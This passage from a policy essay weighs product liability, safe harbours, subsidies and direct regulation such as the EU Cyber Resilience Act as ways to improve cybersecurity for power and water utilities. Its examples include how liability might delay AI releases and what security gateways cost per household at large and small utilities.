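Critics warn that makers facing lawsuits will release useful AI later, charge more for it or refuse to sell it to plants. Getting its model six months later would cost the company with 200 generators about $1 million. Supporters can reply that this model only gives advice and can work behind a one-way link, so the harm it could do is limited and its maker has little reason to delay it. Makers are more likely to delay a model that controls equipment, but its mistakes could hurt someone, so waiting for better tests is easier to defend. Google's experience with Rust also suggests that safer code need not take longer to write.

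Small firms have a stronger complaint, because a large maker can spread legal and insurance costs over thousands of sales, while one claim could bankrupt a company with ten employees. Open-source authors may earn nothing from software that ends up in a power station. The EU directive deals with much of this. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds such software into a controller is liable for the result. A larger maker that uses a small software firm's code can also agree not to recover compensation from that firm. But a small firm that sells its own product directly to the public can still face claims, and must insure itself or sell something less risky.

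Companies may still learn to produce paperwork instead of security, since most of the weak products in OT:ICEFALL were certified. Liability should be less prone to this problem than a checklist, because an injured person can sue over what a product did even if it was certified. The American proposal would have given up some of that advantage by including a safe harbour. With a safe harbour, makers know in advance what is enough, which small firms badly need, but they also have less reason to do anything beyond the list.

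Liability for AI also depends on operators keeping logs and original sensor readings, because nobody can sue over an attack that went unnoticed. A small operator may not be able to afford to keep these records.

### Public money and direct rules

The argument for public money is that an attack on a water supply harms people who never chose the software, and that small utilities have few customers to share the cost of preventing it. If the secure gateway in the earlier example costs $60,000, a utility with 300,000 households would pay 20 cents per household, while one with 3,000 would pay $20. The smaller utility's customers may be no richer, and they can't switch to another water company.

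Congress has partly accepted this argument. In 2021 it provided $250 million over five years for cybersecurity at rural and municipal electric utilities, and $1 billion over four years for cybersecurity in state and local governments. These amounts are modest for the task. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and giving each one $20,000 once would use up $1 billion.

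Subsidies can reward the wrong party. If taxpayers buy the firewall that protects a weak controller, the controller's manufacturer has even less reason to improve it. Supporters of direct regulation would rather require every manufacturer to meet the same requirements, so that a careful company doesn't lose sales to a hasty one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this for connected products. But such rules mostly govern new products, so a town with a 20-year-old controller still needs someone to pay for a new one.

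A government could attach security conditions to its grants to utilities. It might pay only for controllers that have no shared password, can verify commands and keep working without the internet. The grant programme would be a large buyer with bargaining power that each small utility lacks, and manufacturers would have to compete on security to win its business. However, someone would have to test the products, and the grants would have to cover upkeep as well as purchase, because a controller may stay in use for 20 years when the grant may last only five.
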